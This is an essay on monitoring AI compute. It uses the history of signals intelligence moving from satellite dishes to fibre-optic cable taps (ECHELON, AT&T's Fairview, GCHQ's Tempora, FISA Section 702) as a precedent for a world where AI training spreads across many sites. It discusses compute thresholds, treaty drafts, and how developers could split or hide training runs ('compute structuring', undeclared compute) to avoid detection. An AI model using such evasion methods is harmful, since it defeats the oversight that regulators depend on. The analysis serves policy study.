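# The move from satellite to fibre-optic interception as a precedent for monitoring dispersed AI compute

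## The two monitoring problems and the question that links them

From the 1970s the United States and four allies collected international communications by pointing dishes at commercial satellites. Telephone companies then moved most of that traffic to fibre-optic cables, whose signals a dish cannot pick up. People who want to monitor AI development may be facing a similar change. They can find where companies train the largest models because the work takes enormous data centres, which show up in satellite images, but newer training methods make it possible to spread the same work over many smaller sites. Both cases raise the question of what monitors lose, and what they can do about it, when they rely on a single channel that is easy to observe and the activity moves elsewhere.

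Satellite interception means using dishes on the ground to collect the messages that communications satellites relay. A satellite receives a signal from a station on one continent and sends it down to a station on another. The signal it sends down, called the downlink, spreads over a very wide area, and any suitable dish inside that area can pick it up. An agency with such a dish needs no access to the sender, the recipient or the telephone company, and none of them can tell that it is listening. In a fibre-optic cable, however, the light stays inside the glass, so an eavesdropper has to reach the cable itself or get help from the company that runs it.

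ECHELON was the code name of the best-known system of this sort, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) ran with partner agencies in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It targeted the satellites of Intelsat, an organisation that dozens of countries agreed to set up in 1964 to carry traffic between them. Ground stations took in the signals, and computers sorted the messages. Journalists have often used the name for all eavesdropping by the five countries, but internal NSA newsletters that Edward Snowden leaked describe ECHELON as only the Intelsat part of a larger satellite programme. The narrow meaning is more useful for a comparison because the move to fibre took traffic away from the dishes but did not affect the agencies' other methods.

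### Compute and why it sits in so few places

In AI monitoring, the counterpart of the satellite signal is compute, the processing capacity that developers use to train or run AI models. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, to improve its outputs. This takes a vast number of simple arithmetic operations, called FLOP (short for floating-point operations), and their total measures the size of a training run.

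Compute governance, which means overseeing AI development through the hardware it needs, starts from that number because there is no better one. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that they would rather limit models by their capabilities, but they use compute as a proxy because nobody can confidently predict capabilities before training.

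FLOP count the operations in a computing job, while the speed of the machine doing it is measured in FLOP per second. That speed is usually expressed in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, which Scher and colleagues put at 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. In their example, sixteen H100s calculating at the faster 8-bit precision and achieving half their theoretical speed need 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. On the same assumptions, 10²⁶ FLOP would take those chips two centuries. It would take roughly a day at Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis that the research group Epoch AI puts at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

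Developers gather chips in one place mainly because the chips have to keep exchanging results. Usually, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and trains it on its own slice of the data. After every batch, the groups share their changes and average them. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) gives an example in which a batch takes four seconds and the exchange takes one, so the chips lose a fifth of their time. If the exchange runs over the public internet and takes a minute, they spend only about 6 per cent of their time training. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) adds that a single site lets staff maintain all the hardware in one location, and that chips that share memory cope better when some of them fail.

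The result is a small number of very large sites. Epoch AI covers 96 of them, with a combined capacity of 15.1 gigawatts for computing equipment, or 19.6 gigawatts including cooling and other overheads. New York City's peak demand is 11 gigawatts. Epoch AI bases its estimates on satellite images and permits, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends such images as one of several methods for checking compliance with future AI agreements.

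These sites are easy to see, and satellite traffic was easy for the NSA to intercept, because the cheapest way of doing the work happened to expose it. That exposure lasts only as long as the exposed method stays cheapest. Low-communication training, a family of methods that let separate groups of chips exchange updates rarely or in compressed form, weakens the main reason for putting all the chips at one site.

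### Distributed and decentralised training

Policy writers often conflate two forms of training across distant sites, for which Kryś and colleagues propose separate names. In *distributed training*, one organisation trains one model across several distant sites and coordinates the whole process. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 this way, across multiple data centres. The usual motive is electricity. In 2025 the largest training runs already drew well over 100 megawatts, and that much power is easier to find in several places than in one.

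In *decentralised training*, many parties pool their hardware over the internet to train a model. In its full form, there is no central coordinator. Start-ups such as Prime Intellect and Nous Research have trained models with around ten billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) using chips on different continents. Those models were small and scored below conventionally trained models of similar size.

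For a regulator, the difference is whom to address. A distributed run has one organisation behind it, which can report its plans, admit inspectors and stop the run when a court or ministry orders it to. The regulator's difficulty is that it has to know that five sites are working on one model and count them together.

A fully decentralised run would have nobody in that position. Each participant might hold only a few chips, and the network could reorganise and continue when some dropped out, so an order to one participant would achieve very little. But Kryś and colleagues note that no training protocol was fully decentralised when they wrote. Most networks still depended on a central server to combine the updates or on an organisation to assign the work, and a regulator could start with either.

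The distinction does not depend on whether a developer is trying to evade monitoring. A company that openly links three campuses because no local grid can power them all is doing distributed training, and so is a company that hides its chips in rented offices. Kryś and colleagues call one version of hidden distributed training *compute structuring*, in which a developer divides a run into smaller workloads at different cloud providers so that none of them attracts attention. Hardware hidden from the monitoring body is *undeclared compute*, and both forms of training could use it. Much of the argument about dispersal is about undeclared compute, because the monitoring body does not have to search for declared sites.

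### Thresholds in law and in proposals

Whether a site or a training run needs declaring depends on a compute threshold, a size above which reporting or other duties apply. As *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) explains, the drafters of a rule can set the threshold as a total, in FLOP, or as a processing speed, in FLOP per second. The first catches training runs and the second catches machines. The main examples, with the American figures as Rahman gives them, are these:

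| Rule | Threshold | What applies above it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notification, safety evaluation, security duties | In force; enforceable since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Transparency and incident reports; penalties of up to $1 million | In force since January 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the government on the run, cybersecurity and risk management | Revoked in January 2025 |
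| Treaty draft by Scher and colleagues | 10²² FLOP | Advance approval and monitoring | Proposal |
| Same draft | 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ for further training of existing models | Prohibition | Proposal |
| Same draft | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Registration and a declared, monitored site | Proposal |

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act (ai-act-law.eu), a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which brings the duties for models with systemic risk. The European Commission can amend this threshold by delegated act, without a new law, when technical progress makes that necessary. A lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP, given in the Commission's *General FAQ*, helps to decide whether a model is general-purpose.

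According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. The EU AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP may change. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. A higher threshold would limit the systemic-risk duties to runs that need more hardware, which is harder to disperse unnoticed. The current threshold also covers smaller runs, including those that a developer could most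 easily disperse.

The European and Californian thresholds both count the compute used in a training run, and both laws put duties on the developer, who knows how much the run used. Spreading the chips across ten sites doesn't change those duties, but it may reduce the chance that anybody would notice a developer who failed to report. Under these laws, overhead observation can help check developers' declarations but can't replace them.

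Hardware matters far more in the treaty draft. Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want the United States and China to lead a coalition that would halt progress towards artificial superintelligence. They assume that the parties will distrust each other. Their limit on clusters is meant to make the limit on training enforceable. They calculate that if no cluster outside a monitored site exceeds 16 H100-equivalents, a hidden run would need two years to reach the prohibited size. Parties would submit a register of their clusters within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days.

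The draft's definition of a cluster already covers some dispersed chips. It includes chips in the same place, chips with fast links between them (above 25 gigabits per second), and chips at any distance that are networked to work on the same job. A run across a hundred small offices would therefore break the rules, but the offices would be hard to find. The authors also accept that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

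### Four views, and a precedent from outside arms control

Some writers expect monitors to lose sight of AI training as it disperses. Others hold that the largest training runs will stay visible, because the most capable models will keep needing more chips than anyone can hide. A third view is that monitoring can shift to the chips, the companies that make, sell and use them, and the people who do the work. A fourth is that monitoring should not extend to hardware in small offices and private homes, even where it could.

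One author can hold several of these views. Kryś and colleagues warn of an "erosion of detectability" but also expect the biggest cloud companies to keep their lead. Scher and colleagues would track chips from the factory and protect whistleblowers, yet they call the monitoring of consumer computers "certainly not morally desirable". The first three views are predictions that evidence can support or weaken. The fourth is a judgement about what monitoring is worth, and it could be right even if every technical obstacle were removed.

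No published work appears to have compared the monitoring of AI compute with ECHELON and the move to fibre. Writers on AI agreements tend to draw their precedents from arms control. Scher and colleagues, for instance, cite the inventories of warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the hundreds of on-site inspections under the START I nuclear treaty, and the declaration of 97 production facilities under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In each case, governments had agreed to show one another what they possessed.

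Satellite interception did not rest on any such agreement. The agencies intercepted what they could reach, and they lost much of it when telephone companies changed their equipment for commercial reasons. AI monitoring would probably need both monitoring by agreement and monitoring without it. The treaty draft provides for states' own satellites and signals intelligence alongside the registers and inspections, since a register lists only what its compilers choose to include. The history of interception is most relevant to monitoring without agreement, where the watcher has no right of entry and depends on what the other side's technology happens to reveal.

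## What satellite interception lost when traffic moved to fibre

Intelsat's satellites were easy to overhear because of their orbit, about 36,000 kilometres above the equator. A satellite there circles the Earth once a day, so it appears fixed in the sky, and a single beam from it can cover a third of the Earth's surface. When Intelsat first achieved worldwide coverage in the late 1960s, it used only these broad beams, over the Atlantic, Pacific and Indian Oceans.

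### How one dish could collect a satellite's traffic

In the early 1970s, a telephone call from New York to London might run along an ordinary line to an American ground station, which sent it up to a satellite with thousands of other calls and telexes. The satellite amplified the combined signal and sent it back down. A ground station in Britain picked out the traffic for Britain and fed it into the local telephone network. But the signal also reached the rest of western Europe and much of Africa and the Americas, where any large enough dish could collect it.

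The European Parliament (2001), whose committee spent a year investigating ECHELON, compared satellite interception with cable interception. An intelligence service with access to the cables on its own soil can intercept messages that enter or leave the country. With a dish, it can also intercept messages between two foreign countries, provided the satellite beam carrying them covers the dish. The early satellites spread a weak signal over a vast area, so collecting it took a dish 25 to 30 metres across.

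Behind the dish, receivers split the combined signal into separate channels, and further equipment turned each channel back into speech, telex text or fax images. *Inside Echelon*, by the British journalist Duncan Campbell, describes how analysts at older radio listening posts found the few messages of interest by hand. They read printouts and marked any names of people, companies and commodities that were on the NSA's weekly watch lists. The NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, expected the satellites to deliver too many messages to search by hand, so they planned to use computers instead.

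These computers, called Dictionaries, held lists of telephone and fax numbers, addresses, names and topics. They compared each incoming message with the lists, forwarded the matches to whichever agency had asked for them, and discarded the rest. In 1992 William Studeman, a former NSA director, described an unnamed collection system that could take in a million inputs every half hour. Its filters kept 6,500, of which 1,000 met the criteria for forwarding. Analysts usually selected ten of those and wrote one report.

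Selection worked best on text. Campbell's 1999 study for the European Parliament, *Development of surveillance technology and risk of abuse of economic information* (which he usually calls *Interception Capabilities 2000*), found no evidence that any agency could search telephone calls for spoken keywords. Computers could pick out a call by its number or, from about 1995, by the speaker's voice. The agencies' software could turn typed faxes into searchable text but could not read handwriting, so a handwritten fax was fairly safe from selection unless the sender's or recipient's number was on a list.

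The agencies did not need anyone's permission to intercept satellite traffic, as James Bamford, who has written several books on the NSA, stressed in a 2007 talk. He said the NSA only had to put out a dish, and calls, e-mails and data "came down like rain" (Vaas 2007, *NSA Rolls with Tech Changes to Keep Spying*). International law did not stop the agencies either, although Britain and the United States had both ratified a telecommunications convention whose members promised to protect the secrecy of international correspondence. According to *Inside Echelon*, a copy of the convention hung as a joke on the wall at Chicksands, an NSA listening station in England.

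The agencies still needed land for their dishes. Covering every satellite takes sites in several parts of the world, and nobody can put up a 30-metre dish on another country's territory without its consent. The European Parliament concluded that none of the five countries could have run a global system alone. ECHELON therefore depended on permission from close allies, but not from the people and countries whose messages it collected.

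### The first stations

In 1966, before Intelsat could reach the whole world, the NSA set up a programme called FROSTING to collect and process everything that communications satellites sent down. *The Northwest Passage* (2011), the newsletter of the NSA's station at Yakima in Washington state, names its two parts as TRANSIENT, which covered Soviet satellites, and ECHELON, which covered Intelsat. *The Intercept* published the newsletter in 2015.

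ECHELON mainly intercepted Western communications. Campbell (2015) points out in *GCHQ and Me* that the Soviet Union, China and their allies had no equipment to connect to Intelsat until years later, and that the United States was Intelsat's largest owner and user. He published the first account of ECHELON in 1988, using plans from Margaret Newsham, a former employee of the defence contractor Lockheed. Campbell says that US and European authorities denied or ignored most later reports about it. The European Parliament's committee still had to argue from clues such as the size, position and date of each dish. The leaked newsletters have since confirmed the core of both Campbell's account and the committee's.

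Yakima shows what such a station involved. The NSA's surveyors rejected two other sites because of radio interference and a third because it was too far from any sizeable town. Construction began in July 1971. The station was certified on 4 May 1973, according to The Northwest Passage's *YRS Gears Up to Celebrate 40 Years* (2012), and reached full operation on 4 October 1974. By then it had cost about $21.3 million. It had 89 staff, one 30-metre dish and one Univac mainframe, which together covered the Intelsat satellite over the Pacific.

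The dish received everything in the beam, but the station could decode only part of it at a time. Its equipment list includes 30 demodulators for voice channels and 64 for teletype, while an Intelsat satellite of that generation could carry about 4,000 telephone calls at once. Even at the height of satellite interception, the agencies chose a sample of channels to decode.

The other early station, now called GCHQ Bude, was at Morwenstow in Cornwall. It had two dishes, one for the Atlantic satellite and one for the Indian Ocean satellite. Campbell's 1999 study dates the station's first systematic collection to 1971, while the Parliament's report puts its construction in 1972 or 1973. A GCHQ source told Campbell that the NSA paid for it, and a GCHQ document from 2010 confirms that the NSA had long been a major funder of satellite interception.

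Two stations with three dishes between them could then cover Intelsat's whole network, but narrower satellite beams ended this before fibre did. The Intelsat satellites of the 1970s still had global beams but added narrower ones, which covered western Europe, east Asia and the two halves of the United States separately. A narrower beam gives a stronger signal, which customers can receive with a smaller dish, but an eavesdropper outside the beam receives nothing. The agencies therefore needed sites in the eastern United States and in Asia, and by 1980 they had them at Sugar Grove in West Virginia and in Hong Kong.

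Later satellites added even smaller beams, and the agencies responded with more stations. Canada, Australia and New Zealand opened their own from the 1980s. The European Parliament could match the first two generations of satellites to particular stations but had difficulty doing so for later ones. Complete coverage was therefore becoming more expensive while satellites still carried most of the traffic.

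### Why telephone companies moved to fibre

Early copper submarine telephone cables could carry only a few hundred calls at a time, which left plenty of traffic for satellites. Optical fibre removed that limit. TAT-8, the first fibre-optic cable across the Atlantic, opened in 1988 and could carry about 40,000 calls at once. The Intelsat V satellites of the same decade could each carry about 12,000. This comparison somewhat overstates the cable's advantage, because the 40,000 figure assumes equipment that packed several conversations into each channel.

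Fibre then improved faster than satellites did. The Parliament's report gives the capacity of a single optical fibre as 241,920 voice channels, 128 times the 1,890 of a satellite transponder. But a transponder is only one of the many relays on a satellite. Campbell's study put the capacity of the newest Intelsat satellites at 90,000 calls each, equivalent to about 48 transponders, so one fibre could carry as much as two or three of those satellites. A cable contains several fibres, however, and its owners can often raise its capacity by changing the equipment at the ends, which nobody can do with a satellite in orbit.

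Delay was the other weakness of satellites. A signal that travels up 36,000 kilometres and down again takes about a quarter of a second, and the reply takes as long. A signal through a 6,000-kilometre Atlantic cable takes about three hundredths of a second each way. Telephone callers noticed the satellite delay but could tolerate it. It caused more trouble for fax machines and computers, because they exchange a series of short confirmations before and during each transmission and must wait for each one.

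Most telephone companies began to switch to fibre in the late 1990s because, according to Bamford, it was cheaper, better in quality and faster. Satellites lasted only 12 to 15 years, so companies regularly had to decide whether to pay for replacements. The Parliament's report lists ease of interception among the drawbacks of satellites, but none of these accounts suggests that companies switched to escape the NSA, and they would have moved to fibre even if ECHELON had never existed.

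Telephone companies moved to fibre for commercial reasons and had no reason to warn the agencies or wait for them. AI developers likewise have commercial reasons to spread their training across sites, such as the search for electricity, and would not adjust the pace to suit a monitor.

Satellites kept the business that cables served badly, including thinly used routes, remote regions, ships, aircraft, disaster zones and companies' private links to scattered offices. General Motors alone operated 100,000 small satellite terminals in the 1990s. Deutsche Telekom estimated around 2001 that only 15 per cent of the world's population had a connection to the global cable network. The traffic that left the satellites therefore came disproportionately from the busy routes between rich countries.

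### How much traffic left the satellites

No published series follows the satellite share of international traffic from the 1970s to the 2000s. There are only scattered estimates, and they count different things:

| Year | Satellite share | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | "Almost all" | Transoceanic communications, as the US government described them in 2007 |
| 1978 | Roughly half to two-thirds | The same, if cables carried between a third and a half |
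| 2000 | About 8 per cent | Daily international communications to and from Germany (800,000 of 10 million) |
| 2001 | 0.4 to 5 per cent | International communications in Central Europe |

The two later figures come from the European Parliament's report. The German one appears in its discussion of the country's foreign intelligence service, which intercepted satellite traffic. The Central European range comes from the answers that telephone companies in several member states gave to the committee. The figures differ slightly, and the committee did not explain why. Different ways of counting a "communication" or differences between countries could explain the gap. By either figure, satellites carried less than a tenth of the international traffic in a region with plenty of cables. Neither figure covers Africa or central Asia, where the share was probably much higher.

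The figures for 1978 come from a legal dispute over the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which was passed that year. In 2007 the Bush administration wanted Congress to loosen the Act, arguing that technology had changed its effect because satellites had carried almost all transoceanic communications when it was passed. That appears to be an exaggeration, since public evidence from the period indicates that undersea cables already carried between one-third and one-half of the traffic. The government may have had classified evidence for its claim, but it did not publish any.

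If the lower estimate is right, satellite interception could not reach a third or more of transoceanic traffic even in its best years. The share it could reach still fell sharply, from around half or more to less than a tenth on well-connected routes.

The estimate also shows that the NSA had never relied on dishes alone, since until the mid-1970s it collected copies of telegrams from the American cable companies. Geography also made telephone cables easier to intercept. Copper cables needed equipment along the way to boost the signal, so the early ones between Europe and America came ashore in Newfoundland and those to Asia ran through Australia, both of which belonged to partners in the interception alliance. Fibre-optic cables can take the direct route, so the agencies lost some of their old cable traffic as well as their satellite traffic.

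As satellites' share of traffic shrank, the intelligence gathered from them did not fall in proportion. Of the 800,000 communications that passed by satellite to and from Germany each day, the German service ran only about 75,000 through its search computers. The Parliament's rapporteur attributed this to technical limits, such as too little capacity for analysis, rather than to the law. Such a service could lose much of its satellite traffic and still have more than it could process. But it could no longer choose to search the traffic that had moved to cable, which would be a serious loss if its targets had moved too.

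### The alarm of the late 1990s

By the end of the 1990s, people close to the agencies were openly saying that the agencies were in trouble. John Millis, a former CIA officer who ran the staff of the US House intelligence committee, told an audience of CIA veterans that telecommunications were "no longer Sigint-friendly" (Sigint is short for signals intelligence). He explained that anybody within range of a radio message could hear it as clearly as the intended recipient, but traffic was now moving to media that were very hard to reach, and encryption was spreading.

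Campbell quoted these remarks in his 1999 study and largely agreed. He wrote that the agencies had faced substantial difficulties since the mid-1990s, mainly because of fibre, and that these would grow after 2000. He expected many foreign networks on land to end up beyond the agencies' reach. Secretly tapping a fibre meant tampering with the equipment that boosts the signal, and the machinery for handling so much traffic was too large and used too much power to hide. In his 2007 talk, Bamford also called the move to fibre a big problem for the NSA in the late 1990s.

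The European Parliament, whose members were worried about the privacy of Europeans, came to a similar view. Its report found ECHELON's technical capabilities "probably not nearly as extensive" as some of the media had assumed. Many members had read press reports that the system could intercept every e-mail, call and fax on the continent. Dishes could reach only the small part of European traffic that still went by satellite, and the five countries had access to only a very limited proportion of the rest.

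These judgements deserve some caution. None of the people who made them was running an interception agency at the time. Millis was also arguing for money, as he said in the same speech that regaining access would take huge investment. The Parliament had to rely on what governments and telephone companies were willing to tell it, and the agencies cancelled their meetings with its delegation in Washington. Its finding about satellites rests on the companies' figures and is fairly solid, but the one about cables was much harder to check because the agencies' arrangements with cable operators were among their most closely guarded secrets.

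In 1999 Campbell named Iridium, a network of 66 low-flying satellites for mobile telephones, as a system that the agencies could not yet intercept, because each satellite's signal reached only a small area of the ground. Two years later the Parliament's report noted that Iridium had shut down for lack of customers. It later resumed service under new owners. A technology that is hard to intercept still has to make money, and fibre did so much more successfully than Iridium.

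### More dishes for a smaller share

The agencies expanded their satellite stations as traffic moved to fibre, which suggests that satellites were still worth intercepting. Sugar Grove had four satellite dishes in 1990 and nine by November 1998. Campbell's 1999 study used a count of visible antennas to estimate that the five countries had about 40 pointing at Western commercial satellites, up from three in the early 1970s. About 50 more were aimed at Soviet satellites or had been, and some of these may have switched to commercial traffic after the Cold War.

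The growth continued after 2000. *Expanded Communications Satellite Surveillance and Intelligence Activities Utilising Multi-beam Antenna Systems* (Ball, Campbell and colleagues, 2015) reports that the five countries had spent the previous eight years installing a new type of antenna called Torus. Each one can intercept up to 35 satellite beams. The paper links the expansion to the agencies' "Collect-it-all" policy, which appears in the Snowden documents.

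Satellite interception could grow even as satellites' share of traffic shrank, partly because total traffic was growing. An Intelsat satellite of 1971 could carry about 4,000 calls. By 1999 Intelsat had 19 satellites in orbit, and the newest could each carry more than twenty times as many. Some of that capacity went to television, but the amount of private traffic sent by satellite had almost certainly risen. Satellite interception therefore lost its share of the world's communications without necessarily losing volume. Similarly, the AI data centres visible from above could hold more H100-equivalents every year and still account for a shrinking share of the total.

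Antenna counts also measure the agencies' effort and exaggerate how much they gained. Satellites now used dozens of narrow beams instead of a single wide one, so the agencies needed many more antennas just to maintain their existing coverage. The Torus antenna, which picks up 35 beams, was partly a response to that problem.

Automation made satellite interception stations cheaper to run. Yakima needed 89 people to run one dish in 1974. In 1996, a New Zealand television crew secretly filmed the Waihopai station through its windows and found it running by itself at night with one guard inside. The footage also showed Intelsat technical manuals, which confirmed that the station was intercepting Intelsat traffic. A station with so few staff can be worth keeping for a modest amount of traffic.

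The traffic that remained on satellite was sometimes what the agencies wanted. SIDtoday's *Back in Time* (2005), an article in an internal NSA newsletter, called ECHELON "a vital contributor to the global war on terror". An agency's praise for its own programme is weak evidence, but other documents are more specific. SIDtoday's *F6, NSA Texas, and Yakima Research Station Collaborate on Venezuela Survey* (2006) reported that a survey by Yakima and two other NSA units found dozens of links carrying Venezuelan targets' traffic. In 2011 The Northwest Passage reported that analysts had spent two and a half years using foreign satellite traffic to find computer intrusions, and that the traffic was full of them.

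These documents show that a channel can lose most of its share of the traffic and still justify new equipment decades later, because some targets have no better way to communicate. They also show that the NSA no longer treated satellite traffic separately. The same 2011 newsletter mentions that Yakima had started to process small samples of data from Special Source Operations, the NSA division that collects from cables with the help of the companies that run them. None of the documents shows how much useful intelligence the dishes produced before and after the move to fibre, and no agency has published such a figure.

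## How agencies regained access through cables, companies and new laws

An agency needs physical access to a fibre-optic cable to tap it, and most of the cable's length lies on the seabed. Tapping it there in secret requires a submarine, and the agency then has no easy way to bring home so much data. Campbell's 1999 study described clandestine operations of this kind by the NSA and GCHQ. In its study of the leaked documents, *GCHQ and UK Mass Surveillance* (2020), the British campaign group Open Rights Group says that arrangements with companies appear to have largely replaced these operations.

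A cable is much easier to reach where it comes ashore. It ends at a landing station, a building where the operator connects it to the network on land. From there the traffic passes through exchanges, where companies hand it to one another. A few large operators run many of these buildings, and a disproportionate number are in the United States and Britain.

A leaked draft report by the NSA Office of the Inspector General (2009) shows how concentrated the traffic was. Most international telephone calls passed through a small number of switches. In 2003 these switches carried about 180 billion minutes of calls, and a third of those minutes began in, ended in or passed through the United States. In 2002 less than 1 per cent of the world's international internet capacity linked two regions without involving the United States. According to GCHQ's *Special Source Access*, a set of leaked slides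 from early 2010, cables through Britain carried 25 per cent of all internet traffic.

The move to fibre took traffic away from the agencies' satellite dishes but sent much of it through buildings in the countries that had run ECHELON. To intercept it there, the agencies needed the cooperation of the companies that owned the buildings and, in several countries, a change in the law.

### Copying the light and filtering the traffic

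At a landing station or exchange, a technician can fit an optical splitter, a small device that divides the light between two fibres. One fibre carries the signal on to its destination, slightly dimmer but otherwise unchanged, and the other carries a copy to the agency's equipment. The people communicating don't notice, but the company that runs the building almost certainly knows about the splitter.

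The equipment then has to separate the copy into usable parts. The Intelligence and Security Committee (2015), the parliamentary committee that oversees Britain's agencies, published GCHQ's description of one transatlantic cable. Its eight fibres carried 47 streams of data, called bearers, at 10 gigabits per second each. At the standard rate for a telephone call, one bearer can carry about 150,000 calls, while the largest Intelsat satellite of 1999 could carry 90,000. About 100,000 bearers make up the core of the internet. Each e-mail or call travels along them as many small packets, which computers must reassemble before anyone can read or hear it.

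GCHQ reduces this volume in stages. It surveys the bearers for a few seconds or minutes at a time and chooses those most likely to carry something useful. One of its main systems then compares the traffic on those bearers with a list of identifiers of known targets, such as e-mail addresses, and discards everything that does not match. Another system searches far fewer bearers for more complicated patterns that combine three or four criteria. Analysts see the results as a list and decide which items to open.

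The Dictionary computers at the satellite stations had also compared messages with lists of targets, so the agencies already knew how to do this, but they now had to do it on a far larger scale. The committee found that even among messages that matched a known target's identifier, the vast majority went unread because GCHQ did not have enough analysts.

### The American telephone companies

The NSA could build on an existing partnership with AT&T, code-named Fairview, which began in 1985, three years before the first fibre-optic cable across the Atlantic opened. ProPublica and the *New York Times* identified the company from leaked documents in an investigation that Scientific American also published, as *NSA Spying Relies on AT&T's "Extreme Willingness to Help"*. AT&T installed surveillance equipment in at least 17 of its internet hubs, and the NSA spent $188.9 million on the programme in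 2011. NSA maps of Fairview show nine landing stations on the American coasts, and ProPublica's *A Trail of Evidence Leading to AT&T's Partnership with the NSA* matched their positions to stations that AT&T owned.

Until 2001, the law limited what the NSA could take from these cables. The agency could collect calls that were just passing through the United States between two foreign countries. If one end of the link was in the United States, it needed a court order to collect from a wire on American soil, and the inspector general's draft puts the average wait at four to six weeks.

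The same restriction did not apply to the NSA's satellite dishes. By 2001 satellites carried only a small share of the traffic on busy routes, but the NSA could redirect its dishes without asking a court or a company. Three days after the attacks of 11 September, its director, Michael Hayden, approved the collection of terrorist-linked foreign telephone numbers on links between the United States and countries such as Afghanistan. The NSA did this at its foreign satellite sites and those of its Special Collection Service, and its lawyers considered it lawful under existing powers.

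On 4 October 2001 President Bush secretly authorised the NSA to collect from wires inside the United States without a court order. By 7 October three companies were sending it the content of telephone calls. The NSA calculated that these companies gave it access to about 81 per cent of the international calls into and out of the country. ProPublica reported that the largest, with 39 per cent, was AT&T. Most of this access already existed, since engineers could not have built it in three days, and the NSA had lacked only permission to use it more widely.

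The 81 per cent figure measures the NSA's access to calls, not how many it listened to. Between October 2001 and January 2007, the agency targeted about 37,700 telephone numbers and e-mail addresses for content collection under this programme, 92 per cent of them foreign, and wrote 490 reports based on the content.

Internet traffic followed in 2003, when AT&T began forwarding more than a million e-mails a day to the NSA's keyword-selection system. By 2013 the Fairview programme was processing 60 million e-mails a day between people outside the United States. The companies often did the first round of filtering and passed on what they believed the government could legally have. This sometimes caused delays when the NSA sent new instructions.

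### Tempora

Britain's largest cable programme was Tempora, which GCHQ launched in 2011 after trials that began in 2008. Earlier systems had to keep or discard each message as it arrived. Tempora instead discarded bulky material from selected links, such as films and shared music files, and temporarily stored the rest, about 30 per cent of the traffic. It kept content for about three days and metadata (the record of who contacted whom, when and where) for about 30 days. Analysts who learned of a new suspect could therefore look back at messages that had matched nothing on their lists when they arrived.

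GCHQ got its access from companies. The German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* named seven in 2013, including BT, Vodafone Cable and Verizon Business. Leaked documents suggest that Cable & Wireless, which Vodafone bought in 2012, went beyond complying with warrants and helped GCHQ reach two cables owned by the Indian company Reliance Globalcom. Cable & Wireless was Reliance's landing partner in Cornwall. Some of the intercepted traffic went to Bude, one of the two original ECHELON stations. GCHQ had partly converted the station to process data from cables, many of which come ashore nearby.

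Early press reports exaggerated the scale of this interception, mainly because they did not distinguish between cables and the links inside them. The Independent reported that GCHQ had tapped more than 200 fibre-optic cables. The Open Rights Group's study gives the same number, but for 10-gigabit channels, and one cable may contain dozens of these. It counts 63 cables or landing stations that GCHQ could reach through companies. The figure of 20 petabytes a day in EUobserver's *UK spy scheme said to be larger than Prism* is close to what 200 such channels would carry if they were full for 24 hours, so it is best read as a ceiling.

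The main published figures for both countries measure quite different things:

| Figure | Date | What it counts | Capacity or actual use |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,600 links | Early 2010 | All 10-gigabit links on commercial cables through Britain | Neither; the total available |
| About 800 links | Early 2010 | Links that GCHQ could intercept | Capacity |
| 188 links | Early 2010 | Links that GCHQ could survey in rotation | Capacity |
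| 87 links | Early 2010 | Links that GCHQ could send for processing | Capacity |
| 63 cables or landing stations | 2010 | Places where companies gave GCHQ access | Capacity |
| 46 links | May 2012 | Links that could feed Tempora at one time | Capacity |
| 600 million a day | 2012 | "Telephone events" that GCHQ handled | Actual use |
| 13.25 million | First half of 2011 | Internet transactions that the NSA acquired from cables under one US law | Actual use |
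| 60 million a day | 2013 | Foreign-to-foreign e-mails that Fairview processed | Actual use |

By its own count, GCHQ could intercept about half of the links that passed through Britain but could process only about 5 per cent of them at once. It chose those links for their likely intelligence value, so they probably carried much more than 5 per cent of the material it wanted. Five years later, the Intelligence and Security Committee described the same gap and attributed it to limited resources. By then ministers had allowed the committee to publish the reasoning, but the percentages remained secret.

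The figure of 13.25 million, or about 73,000 transactions a day, comes from a US surveillance court ruling that the national security blog emptywheel quotes at length. The much larger number of foreign-to-foreign e-mails shows how much the count depends on the legal category and the stage of filtering at which it is made.

### Laws that opened the cables

In December 2005 the *New York Times* revealed part of the programme that Bush had secretly authorised. Customers sued AT&T, and in January 2007 the government replaced Bush's authorisation with court orders for the collection. It then asked Congress for a new law.

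Congress first passed the *Protect America Act of 2007*, a temporary measure. It narrowed the 1978 Act's definition of "electronic surveillance" to exclude surveillance directed at a person reasonably believed to be abroad, regardless of where the wire was. The Congressional Research Service's *P.L. 110-55, the Protect America Act of 2007* explains that the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence could authorise such collection by signing a certification, without a court order.

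The *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 Amendments Act of 2008* gave the arrangement a longer-lasting legal basis in July 2008. Section 702 of the act allows the government to collect communications at a point inside the United States when the target is a foreigner abroad. In testimony to the Senate, Brand (2016), a member of the board that reviews such programmes, explained that the surveillance court approves the government's certifications and its rules for choosing targets and handling data, but does not approve each target.

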